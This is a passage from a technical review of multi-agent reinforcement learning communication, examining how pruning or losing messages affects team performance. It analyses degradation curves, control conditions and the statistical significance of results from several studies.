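| No limit | 87% (97%) | 100% (100%) | 86% (98%) |
| Silence allowed, no penalty | 89% (93%) | 100% (98%) | 83% (94%) |
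| Penalty from the start | 44% (9%) | 100% (56%) | 79% (41%) |
| Penalty and silence allowed | 67% (26%) | 100% (43%) | 83% (34%) |
| Pruned afterwards (MUTE) | 77% (6%) | 97% (2%) | 81% (23%) |

The early penalty clearly lowered win rates only in 1o_10b_vs_1r. In the other two tasks, win rates were about as high as with pruning, but the teams sent more messages. When there was no penalty for sending messages, agents that could stay silent hardly ever did, because a shared reward gives no agent a reason to send fewer messages.

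The timing of the cut mattered more. When Zuo and colleagues began estimating and pruning after one million steps instead of two, the win rate in 1o_10b_vs_1r fell from 77% to 48%. When they began after half a million, it fell to 25%. Researchers can't tell which messages a team needs until the team has learned to use them.

Starting with a large channel can also prevent learning. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, two gridworld agents learned to coordinate only when they could send one symbol per step with two or three possible values. With more symbols or values, their success rate never rose reliably above 1%. These agents learned both to send symbols and to move by trial and reward. The StarCraft teams learn more like DIAL, since training corrects the sender's numbers through the listener's network, and this probably lets them handle more numbers from the beginning.

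### The shape of a degradation curve

Silencing a finished team gives a single loss. Removing a growing share of its messages gives a curve, and the shape of the curve holds clues about redundancy. In one common model, which *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) uses, a message arrives whole or not at all, and each link loses it independently with probability *p*. Three simple cases then give three shapes:

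| Share of messages lost | Any one of five copies is enough: 1 − *p*⁵ | One message, sent once: 1 − *p* | Five different messages, all needed: (1 − *p*)⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 59% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 67% | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | 41% | 10% | 0% |

When messages are copies of one another, performance stays flat until most of them are cut, then falls steeply. With a single message that has no copy, performance declines gradually. If the team needs every message, performance drops as soon as the first ones are cut.

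In *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025) limited bits instead of messages and found that success held steady at first, then fell steeply. A stationary speaker saw a goal on a grid, and a listener had to reach it. With a tiny penalty on message length, the pair used about 110 bits per episode and always succeeded. A larger penalty cut this to 90 bits without lowering success. Cutting messages to a few bits per episode lowered success to 55%.

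The six possible goals had unequal probabilities, and an ideal code would need only 1.81 bits on average to name one. Most of the 110 bits were therefore unnecessary, which fits the flat part of the curve. The most common goal came up 51.5% of the time, so a listener that always went there would have succeeded about as often as the pair did with messages of a few bits, which means those messages added almost nothing. It is unclear how large a penalty makes success fall steeply, because the text reports 55% success at a penalty of 0.008, while a caption describes success as perfect up to that value.

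Pina and colleagues trained StarCraft agents to send messages of ten numbers, which the software compressed to between two and eight and then approximately restored for the listener. Performance fell gradually as compression increased, as it should if each number holds some information that the others lack. They tested one version of their system in two battles, and in one of them, agents with compressed messages still did much better than agents that sent no messages. The agents trained with compression throughout, so the decline shows what extra capacity contributes, not how much trained agents depend on it.

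An average success rate can fall gradually even when each group fails abruptly, if the groups fail at different levels of communication loss. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested groups of four robots that had trained with perfect communication. In the example runs, all the robots reached their goals with communication off for 75% of the episode, but only one did at 95%. The average success rate over 50 runs declined smoothly.

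### What a flat curve can hide

Zuo and colleagues dropped between 10% and 100% of the messages sent by trained teams, then measured the area under each team's curve of win rate against the share of messages dropped. This area is about equal to the team's win rate if the curve is flat, and close to zero if performance collapses immediately. The pruned team had the largest area in all ten tasks, which they take as evidence that pruning kept the messages that matter.

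In MMM2, the pruned team's area was 0.81, almost as high as its win rate of 86%. It still won about 90% of its battles when nearly 80% of its few remaining messages went missing, so it hardly needed them. The evidence that the surviving messages matter is stronger in Hallway Group, where the pruned team won every time with its messages intact but had an area of only 0.16.

MASIA, which had no limit on its messages, began at a similar win rate in MMM2 but collapsed once it lost more than 20% to 30% of its messages, and its area was only 0.09. It depended heavily on messages in a battle that another team won with almost none. A steep curve may therefore mean that the information is essential, or only that the team never learned to act without it.

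*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) trained agents in small simulated games with perfect communication, then tested them under light, medium and heavy message loss that depended on the distance between agents. In a chasing game, Simple_Tag, the average reward fell from 75.9 to 19.5 under light loss, 10.9 under medium loss and 1.5 under heavy loss. In Simple_Reference, with the same training method, the reward barely fell under light loss, from 51.0 to 49.3, but dropped to 39.1 under medium loss and 4.0 under heavy loss.

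The effect of losing messages depended on the pattern of loss as well as the game. When the links alternated between good and bad periods, the chasing team's performance fell gradually, to 72.9, 67.2 and 54.4.

The experimenters also trained agents without messages. In the chasing game, these agents scored 5.2 when the test channel delivered everything and 71.2 under heavy loss. The channel should not affect the scores of agents that do not communicate, so the test apparently fed them messages they had never learned to use. If so, their score under heavy loss is the closest result to a no-channel control.

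| Game | Trained with messages, all delivered | Trained with messages, heavy loss | Trained without messages, heavy loss | Contribution | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple_Tag | 75.9 | 1.5 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 74.4 |
| Simple_Spread | −138.7 | −191.9 | −169.6 | 30.9 | 53.2 |
| Simple_Reference | 51.0 | 4.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 47.0 |
| Simple_Adversary | −6.7 | −45.3 | −7.8 | 1.1 | 38.6 |

On this reading, communication contributed much less than the steep curves suggest, and perhaps nothing in the chasing game. The standard deviations in that game are about as large as the average rewards, so a contribution of 4.7 is well within the noise. The experimenters instead took the low scores of the agents without messages as proof that communication is critical.

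When agents also lose messages during training, their performance falls less as more messages are cut. Agents trained on the chasing game with 20% of their messages lost scored 70.3 with perfect communication and 68.7 under heavy loss. They may have learned to send messages redundantly or to ignore them. Ignoring them seems more likely, since agents without messages did as well in this game.

In *UC-PSRO* (2026), simulated swarms that had trained under increasing loss of communication succeeded more often as the test removed more messages. The paper offers no definite explanation, but suggests that the training made each agent more decisive. That could explain a high success rate, but not why the rate increased with message loss. The agents may have done best under conditions like those at the end of their training, when they received few messages.

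### Gaps too small to measure

Sometimes performance hardly changes when messages are cut, which makes it unclear whether they have any effect. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, two gridworld agents had to stand on different goals, and each sent the other a one-bit message at each step. On a six-by-six board where both agents saw everything, setting every message to 0 in a trained pair lowered success only from 89.4% to 88.6% and raised the average number of steps from 4.39 to 4.43. When each agent saw only its surroundings, success fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. The experimenters conclude that the messages helped, and helped more when the agents saw less.

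However, drops this small could be due to chance. With 1,000 episodes per condition, chance alone would produce gaps of up to 2.7 percentage points with full view and 4.1 with partial view, 95% of the time. The measured gaps, 0.8 and 1.6 points, would be significant only with about 11,800 and 6,200 episodes per condition. Showing that the gap is larger with partial view would take about 35,000. The experimenters do not report how many test episodes they ran, so their results do not establish that performance drops or that it drops more with partial view.

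Even with enough episodes, the test would cover only one trained pair, and another pair might use its bit differently. Replacing messages with 0 could also hide an effect if the sender already sends 0 most of the time, because few messages would change.

The comparison with a control that had no channel probably exaggerates what the messages contributed. On a ten-by-ten board, where agents saw only two cells away, pairs with messages succeeded 30.8% of the time and pairs trained without them 0.0%. By a rough estimate, two agents wandering at random for the 200 steps of an episode would stand on both goals at once in a few per cent of episodes, so the score of 0.0% suggests that training failed in the control.

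Large gaps can be uncertain too when there are few training runs. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) divided the joints of a simulated robot among several agents. The agents practised with messages inside a learned simulator, but one version had to do the actual task without them. Each version had three runs.

For a four-legged robot with four agents, the average reward was 1,574 with messages and 1,657 without. With two agents, it was 1,836 with messages and 1,491 without, a difference within the variation between runs. For a two-legged robot, it was 2,527 with messages and 982 without, but the three runs without messages had a standard deviation of 1,303. That difference is only about twice its standard error, and with three runs in each condition it could easily have arisen by chance.
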